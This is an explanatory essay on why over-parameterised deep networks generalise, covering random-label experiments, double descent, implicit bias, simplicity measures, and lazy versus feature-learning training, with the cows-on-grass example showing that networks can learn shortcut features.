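# Why over-parameterised deep networks find useful features, and why these may not be the features people want

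## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, which a computer tunes until the function gives the right answers on a collection of examples. These networks recognise objects in photographs, translate between languages and write text. Many have enough constants to memorise their examples, and statisticians long expected such functions to do badly on new examples, but they usually do well. The first half of the puzzle is why tuning settles on patterns that hold beyond the original examples. The second half is that a pattern can hold on new examples and still not be the one the designers intended.

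### Networks, features and tests

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system by four components: an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. In a network that labels photographs, the input x is a list of pixel brightnesses, and the output f(x; θ) is a score for each possible label. Here θ is the network's parameters, the numbers that can be adjusted. The architecture is the fixed plan of the calculation, which runs in layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer below by its own parameters, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The number of neurons in a layer is its width.

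Training starts from random parameters. The objective L(θ) measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels on the training examples. Gradient descent, the learning rule, works out for every parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower L, and then moves all of them a short step in the direction that lowers it:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here ∇L is the list of those slopes and η is the step size. In practice the computer estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent) and repeats the step many thousands of times, using a new batch each time. The formula contains no information about new photographs or what a cow is.

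A feature is a property of the input that a network computes and can use for its prediction. For example, one neuron's output might be high when an image contains a vertical edge, and another's when it contains a patch of green texture. The network learns these features during training; nobody specifies them in advance. The intended feature is the one the designers want the network to use. Many papers call it the core or signal feature.

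To check whether training has worked, designers score the network on a test set, which is a random selection of labelled examples held back from training. Ordinary test accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data, and a network generalises, in the usual sense, if this accuracy is high. A network interpolates if it fits every training example exactly, and it is over-parameterised if it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to interpolate.

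On the classical view, a model that interpolates, meaning that it fits its training data exactly, is likely to predict new data poorly. For example, a wiggly curve drawn through a dozen noisy measurements will predict the thirteenth worse than a straight line that misses most of them. The classical rule is therefore to choose a medium-sized model, large enough to express the real pattern but too small to fit the noise. Deep networks routinely break this rule and still generalise better than classical theory can guarantee or explain, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge.

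### The random-label experiment

A very simple experiment made the problem hard to ignore. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The figures below are for runs without explicit regularisation, meaning no added measures against overfitting such as a penalty on large weights.

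| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

With random labels there is no pattern to learn, and guessing among ten classes gives a test accuracy of about 10%. Yet the networks fitted the training set perfectly or almost perfectly, which they can only have done by memorising the label of each image. Training took longer only by a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the photographs with pure noise, and the network still fitted the labels. On ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels and scored 0.11% on the test images.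 With the true labels and no regularisation, the same network scored 59.80% on the test images.

When the experimenters corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose gradually as that fraction increased. A single network can therefore learn the real pattern from the correct labels and also memorise the corrupted ones.

Zhang and colleagues give a short proof that none of this needs a special architecture. They show that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct examples of d numbers each. They use d weights to project the examples onto a single direction, so that each becomes a different number, and then sort the examples by that number. Each example gets its own neuron, with a threshold just below the example's number, so that the neuron outputs zero for every example lower in the order.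 This uses n thresholds. They then set the n output weights in order, starting with the lowest example. Each weight corrects the output for its own example without changing the outputs for earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, at the image size in these experiments, the construction needs about 102,000 weights, and the small Inception network has sixteen times as many.

Classical theory bounds the gap between training and test accuracy by the network's capacity, roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. If a network can fit any labels, the bound permits any test accuracy. The bounds remain true but are too loose to be useful here, as the overview essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explicitly notes. This conclusion is narrower than people sometimes claim. Capacity alone can't explain the test accuracy, because the small Inception network had the same capacity in the run that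 scored 86% and in the run that scored 10%. The table also shows that the plain network has slightly more parameters than Inception but scores 33 points lower on the true labels.

Regularisation doesn't explain generalisation either. Adding random crops of the images raised Inception's test accuracy to 89.31%, a real gain but small beside the 76-point difference between true and random labels. Gradient descent's success at reaching zero training error is also not enough. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) observes that proving this success may reveal nothing about generalisation, because optimisation succeeds on random labels too. The remaining explanation is that the network and its training method, given data with a real pattern, settle on one of the many solutions that fit. Researchers call this preference implicit bias, and the leading candidate for its form is a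 preference for simple functions.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured how test error changes as a model's capacity grows. Their clearest example is a model with N fixed random features, in which training adjusts only the weights on the features. They fitted it to 10,000 handwritten digits. As N grew, test error first fell and then rose, as the classical view predicts. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the number of features equals the number of examples and the model first interpolates, and there the classifier was useless. Past that point, error fell again and went below its earlier minimum. This second fall gives double descent its name, and the size at which a model first interpolates is called the interpolation threshold.

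Two-layer networks with all their weights trained gave a similar curve. On 4,000 digits with ten possible labels, the threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of example and label. A network of that size has only about fifty hidden neurons.

Intuitively, the peak occurs because a model at the threshold has just enough freedom to fit every example, so there is essentially one way to do it, however contorted the noise makes that fit. A larger model can fit the examples in many ways, some of them smooth. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this with ten points on a plane. A fit with 40 random neurons needed coefficients with a total size of about 695 (suitably scaled), while a fit with 4,000 neurons needed about 159 and produced a visibly smoother curve. But a larger model benefits only if something selects a smooth fit. In the random-feature experiments, the researchers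 deliberately chose the smallest coefficients. They conjectured that gradient descent does something comparable in a real network, which was compatible with their results.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that double descent leaves the textbook decomposition of error into bias and variance intact. Variance, the amount by which the fitted function would change with a different sample of data, rises sharply near the threshold and can fall again beyond it. Double descent also does not imply that a larger model always generalises better. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reports earlier findings that noisy labels make the peak higher, although *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found a peak on a standard image set with no artificial noise.

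Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, are more dismissive of double descent. They argue that its shape depends on measuring complexity by parameter count, which may be a poor measure for networks, and that suitable regularisation should remove the peak. They also note that the peak generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. These points seem right, and they make double descent a poor guide to choosing a network's size, but it is still a counterexample to the claim that interpolation must ruin prediction. Mathematicians can characterise the curve rigorously in linear models, random-feature models and kernel models (which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs). For deep networks, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) calls a complete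 theory elusive.

### A classifier that recognises cows by grass

Every test figure so far is ordinary test accuracy, which measures how often the network is right on new examples from the same distribution as its training data. Two networks can have the same test accuracy for different reasons.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, give the best-known example. They ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the top tags included "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, "cow" was missing from the top five tags. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts the label "cow" very well. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) interpret the failure this way in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They use the term "shortcut" for a feature that predicts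 the label in the training data but isn't the intended feature, and that fails when its link to the label breaks. Other papers call these spurious features.

An ordinary test set can fail to reveal that a classifier relies on the wrong feature. Suppose half the photographs from some source show a cow, and grass appears in 95% of the cow pictures and 5% of the others. A classifier that detects only grass will score 95% on a test set from this source, while one that looks for the animal but errs on one picture in ten will score 90%. Choosing by test accuracy therefore favours the grass detector, and a larger test set would only measure the same two accuracies more precisely. Someone who already suspected grass could separately score the few cow pictures without it, but the overall accuracy gives no reason to suspect it. If every cow picture contained grass and no other picture did, detecting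 grass and correctly detecting cows would give the same answer on every picture the source could supply.

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy dataset in which shape, number of white pixels and position in the frame each perfectly distinguished stars from moons. Their network used position, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer matched the label. They note that nothing in the training data indicates that people wanted the network to use shape.

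Exposing a shortcut takes a distribution shift, a difference between the data a network is trained on and the data it is later used on. Beery and colleagues measured the effect of one using pictures from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of pictures taken at the same sites on other days, and 41.04% of pictures from new sites with much the same mix of species. Sites differ in lighting and cameras as well as background. Cropping the pictures to the animal cut both error rates by more than half, to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at the original ones.

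### Are large language models over-parameterised?

The experiments above concern image classifiers with many more parameters than training pictures. A large language model, which learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, has fewer parameters than training tokens. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. A well-known recipe for making the best use of computing power recommends about 20, but *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) describes training far beyond that as typical of modern models.

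Counting parameters against tokens is crude, so Morris and colleagues measured storage directly. They trained small language models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, meaning that anything a model retains is memorised. They found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text is roughly 7 terabytes. Compressing the text would narrow this gap but come nowhere near closing it. Estimates of capacity vary, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for very small models of the same general type. A lower figure would strengthen the conclusion that the larger model cannot interpolate its training text.

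The same arithmetic shows why the image networks could memorise random labels. A label chosen at random from ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 labels carry about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit for each of Inception's parameters. An image classifier has to store only one label per picture, whereas a language model has to store one for every token.

A large language model is usually not over-parameterised in the strict sense during its main training, so results that depend on interpolation, such as double descent, should be applied to it with care. In the experiments of Morris and colleagues, double descent began when the data started to exceed the model's capacity in bits. Today's large models are trained well past that point.

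However, developers commonly train a finished language model further on a much smaller dataset, perhaps a few thousand worked examples of the behaviour they want. A model with billions of parameters is clearly over-parameterised for that dataset. The argument about cows and grass applies whatever the number of parameters, because it requires only that two features predict the label about equally well in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues warn that very large datasets still contain many such features.

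## How training picks one solution among the many that fit the data

Implicit bias is the preference for some fitting solutions over others. It comes from the starting point, the update rule and the architecture, and is not an explicit term in the objective. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), researchers believe that implicit bias is a key reason why networks generalise, but they disagree about whether its main source is gradient descent or the architecture.

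### One example and two weights

A model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights. If its only training example has inputs (1, 2) and label 5, any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it exactly. These include (w₁, w₂) = (5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (1, 2).

Let the objective be half the squared error, ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². Its slopes are the error multiplied by the inputs:

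∇L = (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2)

Every step of gradient descent therefore moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). Suppose they start at (0, 0) and the step size is 0.1. The error is −5, so the first step moves them to (0.5, 1). The prediction is now 2.5, which halves the error, and the second step moves them to (0.75, 1.5). Each step is half as long as the one before, and the weights approach (1, 2).

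The weights (1, 2) are the shortest that fit. Their length, or norm, is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24, while the norm of (5, 0) is 5. The solutions all lie on a line at right angles to the direction (1, 2), so by Pythagoras's theorem any move along that line from (1, 2) makes the weights longer. The starting point also affects which solution gradient descent reaches. From (4, 0), it ends at (4.2, 0.4), the solution nearest to where it began.

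The same argument works for any linear model with more inputs than examples. Each step adds multiples of the examples' input vectors to the weights, so weights that start at zero never gain a component at right angles to all of those vectors. Such a component would make the weight vector longer without changing the fit. Zhang and colleagues pointed this out in the paper that reported the random-label experiment.

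The minimum-norm solution relies more on the second input only because that input is larger. The first input supplies 1 × 1 = 1 of the 5 units in the prediction, and the second supplies 2 × 2 = 4. Nothing in the data justifies this split, since either input alone could explain the label. If a new example has inputs (1, 0), the model predicts 1, even if the first input was what determined the label.

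More data can remove this preference. Suppose the label is always five times the first input, and we add two examples, (1, 0) and (1, 4), both with label 5. Only the weights (5, 0) fit all three examples, and least squares finds them even though the second input is often larger. In general, once there are more independent examples than inputs, least squares has a single best solution, even if noise prevents an exact fit. Doubling the size of an input then halves its weight and leaves every prediction unchanged. But gradient descent usually still fits the larger inputs first, so training that stops early keeps some of the preference.

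Changing the architecture can also change which solution training finds, even with the same data and update rule. Suppose each weight is the square of a parameter, so that w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂². The model can still use any weights that aren't negative, but the slope for each parameter now contains the parameter itself, so parameters that are already large grow faster. With very small steps, whenever w₁ grows by some factor, w₂ grows by the square of that factor. If both weights start at 0.0001, they end near 0.016 and 2.49, and the second input supplies more than 99% of the prediction. As the starting values shrink towards zero, the result approaches (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) cites related results for networks with several linear layers, where gradient descent favours low-rank solutions,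 which are built from a few independent patterns.

### Classification and maximum margins

For a classifier, getting the label right matters more than the exact size of the score. With labels of +1 and −1, the score times the correct label, m, is positive when the classifier is right. A common objective, the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), keeps falling as m grows but never reaches zero. Once gradient descent has classified every example correctly, it can still lower the loss by making the weights larger, so their length grows without limit. But their direction converges, and the labels depend only on that direction.

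For large m, the loss on an example is about e⁻ᵐ, so an example with m = 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much to the loss as one with m = 20. The examples with the smallest m therefore have the most influence on training, and the weights gradually turn towards the direction that makes the smallest m, called the margin, as large as possible for weights of a given length. This is the maximum-margin solution. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* cites Soudry and colleagues (2018), among others, for results of this kind.

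In the small example, let the point (1, 2) have label +1 and (−1, −2) have label −1. Weights of length 1 that use only the first input give a margin of 1, and weights that use only the second give a margin of 2. The direction (1, 2) again gives the largest margin, about 2.24, and the larger input again supplies four fifths of the score.

### When fitting noise does little harm

A minimum-norm solution can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting. This can happen, for instance, with 100 examples that each have one informative input, which is +1 or −1, and a million tiny inputs, each randomly +0.001 or −0.001. The label is the informative input plus some noise.

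The signs of the tiny inputs act as a fingerprint for each example. The fingerprints of two examples are almost uncorrelated, because their signs match about as often as they differ. To fit the noise in one label, training adds a multiple of that example's fingerprint to the weights. This shifts the prediction for that example by the full amount needed, but shifts the prediction for a new example by only about a thousandth as much. All 100 corrections together shift a new prediction by about 1% of the typical label noise.

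The model could also use the fingerprints to memorise the real pattern, but this would take a much longer weight vector. A weight of 1 on the informative input captures the pattern in all 100 examples and adds 1 to the squared length, while a separate correction of the same size for each example would add about 100 in total. The minimum-norm solution therefore puts about 99% of the pattern on the informative input and uses the fingerprints to fit what is left, which is mostly noise. This works only if there are many more tiny inputs than examples. With about 100 tiny inputs of the same total size, the corrections would interfere badly with each other, which causes the peak in double descent.

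*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes how Bartlett and colleagues found the same division in linear regression and in simplified two-layer networks. The fitted function is the sum of a simple part, which predicts, and a spiky part, which memorises the training data. Memorising wrong labels harms prediction more in trained image networks, as Zhang and colleagues showed by training on corrupted labels. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, both in training and in the world, any method will have at least 10% error on new labels, even if it fits its training set perfectly.

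### The case for the architecture

Some researchers give gradient descent a much smaller role. They argue that most parameter settings already compute simple functions, so almost any method of fitting the data will find a simple one. An architecture can have this simplicity bias before training.

A single neuron can illustrate this. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. If each of the three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve always output 0, four always output 1, and each of the other eleven computes a different function. Suppose the neuron is trained on three of the four possible inputs, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all with label 0. Thirteen settings fit, including the twelve that always output 0. A random choice among the thirteen therefore gives the constant-0 function with probability 12/13, although one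 other function fits the data equally well.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, credit Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) with early evidence that random parameters produce some functions far more often than others. Mingard and colleagues applied the idea to trained networks by treating stochastic gradient descent as a kind of Bayesian sampling, which starts with randomly distributed parameter settings, discards those that contradict the data, and draws from the rest. In 2025 they attributed generalisation to a built-in bias towards functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, those that a short computer program can produce.

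Madhow and Wang prove a version of the claim for deep networks. Their learner picks parameters uniformly at random from all the settings, within a fixed range, that fit the training data to a small tolerance. They suppose that a small network, w neurons wide and d layers deep, computes the true function. The learner uses a much larger network, W wide and D deep. With high probability, the fraction of new inputs on which it is wrong is then at most about

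w × d × W × D / n

where n is the number of examples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof counts the ways the large network can reproduce the small one. The large network can switch off its surplus neurons in each layer by giving them strongly negative constant terms, so that they output zero. The weights on connections out of those neurons are then multiplied by zero and can take any value. If the large network has 1,000 neurons per layer and the small one has 10, this frees 990,000 of the million weights between two layers. The remaining weights must stay within narrow ranges but don't need exact values. One good small network therefore corresponds to a large volume of good settings in the large network.

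A network that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 500 random training examples with probability 0.9⁵⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10²². As the number of examples grows, the volume of bad parameter settings that still fit shrinks exponentially. The settings that produce the good network continue to fit, so eventually almost every setting that fits is a good one.

This is a proof about a learner that nobody could run, as Madhow and Wang acknowledge. For a small network 10 wide and 3 deep inside a large one 1,000 wide and 10 deep, the product is 300,000, so the bound requires more than that many examples. That is still much less than the roughly 9 million weights in the large network. The theorem also extends to corrupted labels, but if a fixed fraction of them is wrong, the bound on the error is roughly that fraction multiplied by W, so 1% of corrupted labels makes the bound useless for a network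 1,000 neurons wide. Most importantly, the counting argument gives its guarantee only if a small network explains the data.

### Testing the two accounts with random search

If good generalisation comes mostly from the architecture, then networks found without gradient descent should generalise about as well as those found with it. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports an early test on VGG13, an image network, using 11 gradient methods and 2 methods that don't follow the gradient. All 13 trained networks generalised far better than a linear model, though not equally well. This suggests that good generalisation doesn't require one particular update rule. But all 13 methods improve the parameters step by step and could share a bias.

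Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) showed in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* that a network can fit its training data and still fail on new data. They fitted 11 training examples using an altered objective that also pushed the network to get five test examples wrong. Ordinary training did not reveal such solutions.

Chiang and colleagues then compared gradient descent with methods that use no gradients. The simplest, guess and check, redraws all the parameters at random until the network fits the training data. They used a small image network with more than 10,000 parameters and two-class versions of standard image sets, with 2 to 32 training examples. In this setting, the networks found without gradients generalised about as well as those trained by stochastic gradient descent.

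This is strong evidence that some generalisation doesn't require gradient descent. The samples are tiny because random networks rarely fit many labels by chance. A network that matched each label independently with probability one half would fit 32 labels about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Random networks do better than this on labels with a simple pattern, but nobody can run guess and check on 50,000 photographs. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the architecture alone would be enough at the size of a normal training set.

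Results on network size make it harder to draw a general conclusion. In matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the network's output is a product of matrices, guess and check provably generalises worse as the matrices get wider. Gradient descent does better there, so the method of training matters. Making the network deeper, by multiplying more matrices together, improves guess and check. Madhow and Wang's upper bound on the error becomes weaker with both width and depth, but this doesn't show that the actual error increases.

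The two toy models above differ in how much the architecture alone favours one solution. In the linear model with inputs (1, 2), it contributes almost nothing. If the weights can range from −5 to 5, a random choice among those that fit can make the second input supply anything from 0 to 10 units, and only gradient descent favours 4. In the single neuron with 27 settings, a random choice already favours the constant function. Real networks probably lie somewhere between these cases, and where they lie may vary with the architecture and the data. There is much better evidence that gradient descent is unnecessary than that it makes no difference.

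### Wilson's case that deep learning is not special

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the puzzle has been overstated. In his view, benign overfitting, double descent and the success of over-parameterisation all appear in much simpler models, and decades-old statistical tools can explain them. The common ingredient, which he calls a soft inductive bias, is a model that can represent almost anything, combined with a preference for simpler solutions that doesn't rule out complex ones.

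Wilson's main example is a polynomial, a curve of the form w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² and so on, with terms up to the 150th power. He adds a penalty that is heavier for higher powers. If the data lies on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, because the higher terms would increase the penalty without improving the fit. If the data is pure noise, the same polynomial uses the higher terms and fits the noise perfectly. In a related test, he fitted polynomials of order 2, order 15, and order 15 with this penalty to three kinds of data, 100 times each. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the others at every training set size.

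Wilson also points to a Gaussian process, a classical method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. It fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly with some of the labels changed, and its accuracy on new pictures declined steadily as more were changed. Zhang and colleagues saw very similar results in networks. Wilson concludes that their experiment discredits some measures of capacity but not other parts of the classical theory.

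One of the tools he has in mind is a bound for individual models. Before seeing the data, choose a probability P(h) for every possible model h, with the probabilities adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

The bound doesn't depend on the size of the full set of models. If P(h) is higher for models with shorter descriptions, a network with millions of parameters gets a good guarantee as long as its file compresses well. Suppose a network fits 50,000 examples exactly and compresses to 1,000 bytes. With δ = 0.05, the bound on its error is about 24%. A model that memorises 50,000 random labels from ten classes needs about 166,000 bits for the labels alone. Its bound is above 100% and so guarantees nothing, which is correct for random labels. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% for a real network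 on CIFAR-10.

Wilson argues that optimisers play a minor role because the solutions that generalise take up a larger share of the space as a network grows. He cites the guess-and-check results and work in which full-batch gradient descent nearly matched stochastic gradient descent. He accepts that an optimiser's biases can help, but denies that reasonably good generalisation depends on them. The matrix-factorisation result is an exception to his account of wide models, and the guess-and-check experiments used very few examples.

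Wilson's central argument holds up well, because a polynomial that fits noise and still predicts structured data refutes the idea that only deep networks can do both. But Wilson chose the polynomial's preference himself and wrote it down as a penalty. In a network the preference is implicit, and Wilson calls it an open question why larger models appear to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. He also agrees that networks are distinctive in other ways. The most relevant is that they learn their own features, whereas most other models combine features fixed in advance.

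The bound also covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, so a compact grass detector would have the same guarantee as an equally compact and accurate cow detector.

### Why "simple" needs a stated measure

Both accounts, and Wilson's, explain generalisation by a preference for simple solutions. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks may favour simple functions, but object that this does not explain why favouring them should lead to good predictions.

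Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that classical theory had an answer because it applied simplicity to a whole class of models. Its capacity bounds are theorems about such classes, and they don't assume that the world is simple. The newer explanations apply simplicity to individual models, and the researchers know of no comparable theorem for these. In their view, the name "Occam's razor", the old maxim to prefer simpler explanations, makes a substantial assumption look like an established principle.

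Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that Wilson's bound is not a counterexample, even though it is a theorem about individual models. They point out that bounds of this type are tight only when the models that fit the data are also probable under the chosen P(h). The bound is valid for any P(h) chosen in advance, but its usefulness depends on an assumption about the data. This seems correct, since a different code could give short descriptions to irregular functions and long ones to smooth functions. The bound would then still hold, but it would guarantee very little about image classifiers.

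The same dependence on measurement appears in the model with inputs (1, 2) and label 5:

| What counts as simplest | Weights on the original inputs | Units supplied by the second input |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squared weights | (1, 2) | 4 of 5 |
| The same, after halving the scale of the second input | (2.5, 1.25) | 2.5 of 5 |
| Smallest sum of absolute weights | (0, 2.5) | 5 of 5 |
| Fewest inputs used | (5, 0) or (0, 2.5) | 0 or 5 of 5 |

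Every solution in the table fits the data perfectly. Changing the units adds no information, but it changes which solution has the smallest norm. Counting parameters is no more reliable. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter but can oscillate fast enough to fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of suitably chosen points.

Another candidate is flatness, which means that small changes to a solution's parameters hardly affect the training loss. Wilson notes that flat solutions are easier to compress because their parameters need less precision, but also that rewriting the same function with different parameters can change its flatness, and that flatter solutions don't always generalise better. For example, when a two-layer network learns to tell whether two particular bits of a longer input differ, every flattest solution provably generalises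 if the first layer has no constant terms, but with constant terms at least one flattest solution is wrong on every input outside the training set.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap. They find the assumption that the world is simple too strong and too vague to explain much. Another possibility is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. The most modest option is to study one domain at a time. They cite Teney and colleagues (2025), who argue that the simplicity bias of common networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

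This last approach looks the most promising because it turns a general appeal to simplicity into claims that experiments can check. Researchers can define a measure, test whether training favours solutions that score low on it, and then test separately whether those solutions predict well on a given kind of data. Checking whether the solutions use the intended feature requires a third test, because none of these measures depends on what the designers wanted.

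## When and how a network's features change during training

How much a deep network's features change during training depends on the set-up. In lazy training, the features stay almost exactly as they were at random initialisation, yet the network still fits every training example. In rich training, they change substantially.

### Lazy training as a linear approximation

Close to its starting parameters θ₀, a network behaves much like its first-order expansion:

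f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output for input x changes as each parameter changes. The right-hand side can still be a complicated function of x, but the parameters are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added. It is therefore a linear model whose inputs are the slopes the network happened to have at the start of training.

This approximation is always accurate for the first few steps. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, use the term "lazy training" for the less expected case in which it stays accurate until training stops.

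A model with two parameters shows both outcomes. Let f(x) = α(uv − 1)x, where u is a first-layer weight, v is a second-layer weight, and α is a fixed output scale. Both weights start at 1, so the output starts at zero. The only training example has x = 1 and label 1, so a perfect fit requires uv = 1 + 1/α.

If α is 100, the product uv only has to rise to 1.01, and each weight ends at about 1.005. If α is 0.1, the product has to rise to 11, and each weight ends at about 3.32. The linear approximation leaves out the term α(u − 1)(v − 1), which makes up 0.25% of the final output in the first case and 54% in the second. Both models fit the example perfectly, but the first layer changes much only in the second.

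### The neural tangent kernel

In lazy training, a single function describes how learning from one example affects the prediction for another. Suppose gradient descent takes one step on an example x′ with label y′, using half the squared error. The parameters move by −η(f(x′) − y′)∇f(x′). By the first-order expansion, the prediction for any other input x then changes by

−η (f(x′) − y′) K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

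K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). If K(x, x′) is large, correcting the prediction for x′ also changes the prediction for x a lot. If it is zero, the correction does not change the prediction for x.

In the two-parameter model, K(x, x′) = α²(u² + v²)xx′. Training raises u² + v² from 2 to 2.02 when α is 100, and from 2 to 22 when α is 0.1. A lazily trained network therefore keeps almost the same kernel throughout training, and mathematicians can calculate its predictions from that kernel and the training data. The result about minimum-norm solutions also applies, so gradient descent finds the smallest parameter change that fits the data in the linear approximation.

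The architecture determines the kernel, so it also determines which functions a lazy network learns easily. Simon and colleagues note that the kernel can predict a linearised network's average test error accurately. The kernel can't account for a network that finds new features, because it fixes the similarity between two inputs before the network is trained on any labels.

### Output scale and initial weights

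Chizat and colleagues argue that lazy training has less to do with over-parameterisation than with scale. Their test compares how fast the loss falls with how fast the network's slopes change. For squared error, training is lazy if

(distance between the initial outputs and the labels) × (curvature) / (slope)²

is much smaller than 1. Slope and curvature here describe how the outputs depend on the parameters. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the curvature by α and the squared slope by α², so the whole quantity shrinks as 1/α, provided that the initial outputs stay near zero. In the two-parameter model it is 1/(2α), which gives 0.005 when α is 100 and 5 when α is 0.1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network can train lazily without meeting it.

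Larger initial weights have much the same effect as a larger output scale. In a network with q layers, ReLU neurons (which replace negative values with zero) and no constant terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^q. With ten layers, that factor is 1,024, so a modest change to the initial weights can move a deep network from one kind of training to the other.

Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues that shows the difference. A network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate a "teacher" network with three neurons, using pairs of numbers as inputs. With an output scale of 0.1, the 200 neurons' weights grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. With a scale of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. In a version with 100 inputs, Chizat and colleagues found that test performance got worse as they increased the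 initial weights, until it levelled off at that of the linear approximation.

Chizat and colleagues also made standard convolutional image networks train lazily. (A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image.) Accuracy fell until the networks did no better than some classical linear methods. They conclude that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning on difficult tasks, and the evidence supports this conclusion for these networks.

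Lazy training may still matter for models that have already been trained. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning language models on small datasets is nearly linear in the parameters. If so, fine-tuning mostly reweights features the model already has.

### Why infinite width can freeze features

Researchers often study networks in the limit of infinitely many neurons per layer, where the mathematics is simpler. Whether very wide networks can learn features depends on how the output and the step size change with width, though for a while the infinite-width limit seemed to imply that they can't.

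The table shows roughly how each quantity scales with n, the number of neurons in a network with one hidden layer. The network's output is the sum of the neurons' outputs, with random positive and negative signs, divided by either √n or n.

| | Total divided by √n | Total divided by n |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | about 1 | about 1/√n |
| Slope of the output for one neuron's weights | 1/√n | 1/n |
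| Step size | fixed | proportional to n |
| Movement of one neuron's weights in a step | 1/√n | about 1 |
| Change in the network's output in a step | about 1 | about 1 |

Each training step changes the output by a useful amount whether the sum of the n neurons' outputs is divided by √n, or by n with larger steps, because each neuron contributes a change of about 1/n in the same direction. With division by √n, each neuron has to move only a little to make this contribution. At a width of 10,000, its weights move by about 0.01 in a step, and in the infinite-width limit they don't move at all. With division by n and larger steps, each neuron moves by the same amount however wide the network is.

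In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) proved a result for a broad family of scaling rules. If training neither blows up nor stalls as width grows, the infinitely wide network either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The standard rule in common software leads to a fixed kernel. Under that rule, the largest step size that keeps training stable shrinks in proportion to 1/width, and steps that small leave the features unchanged in this limit.

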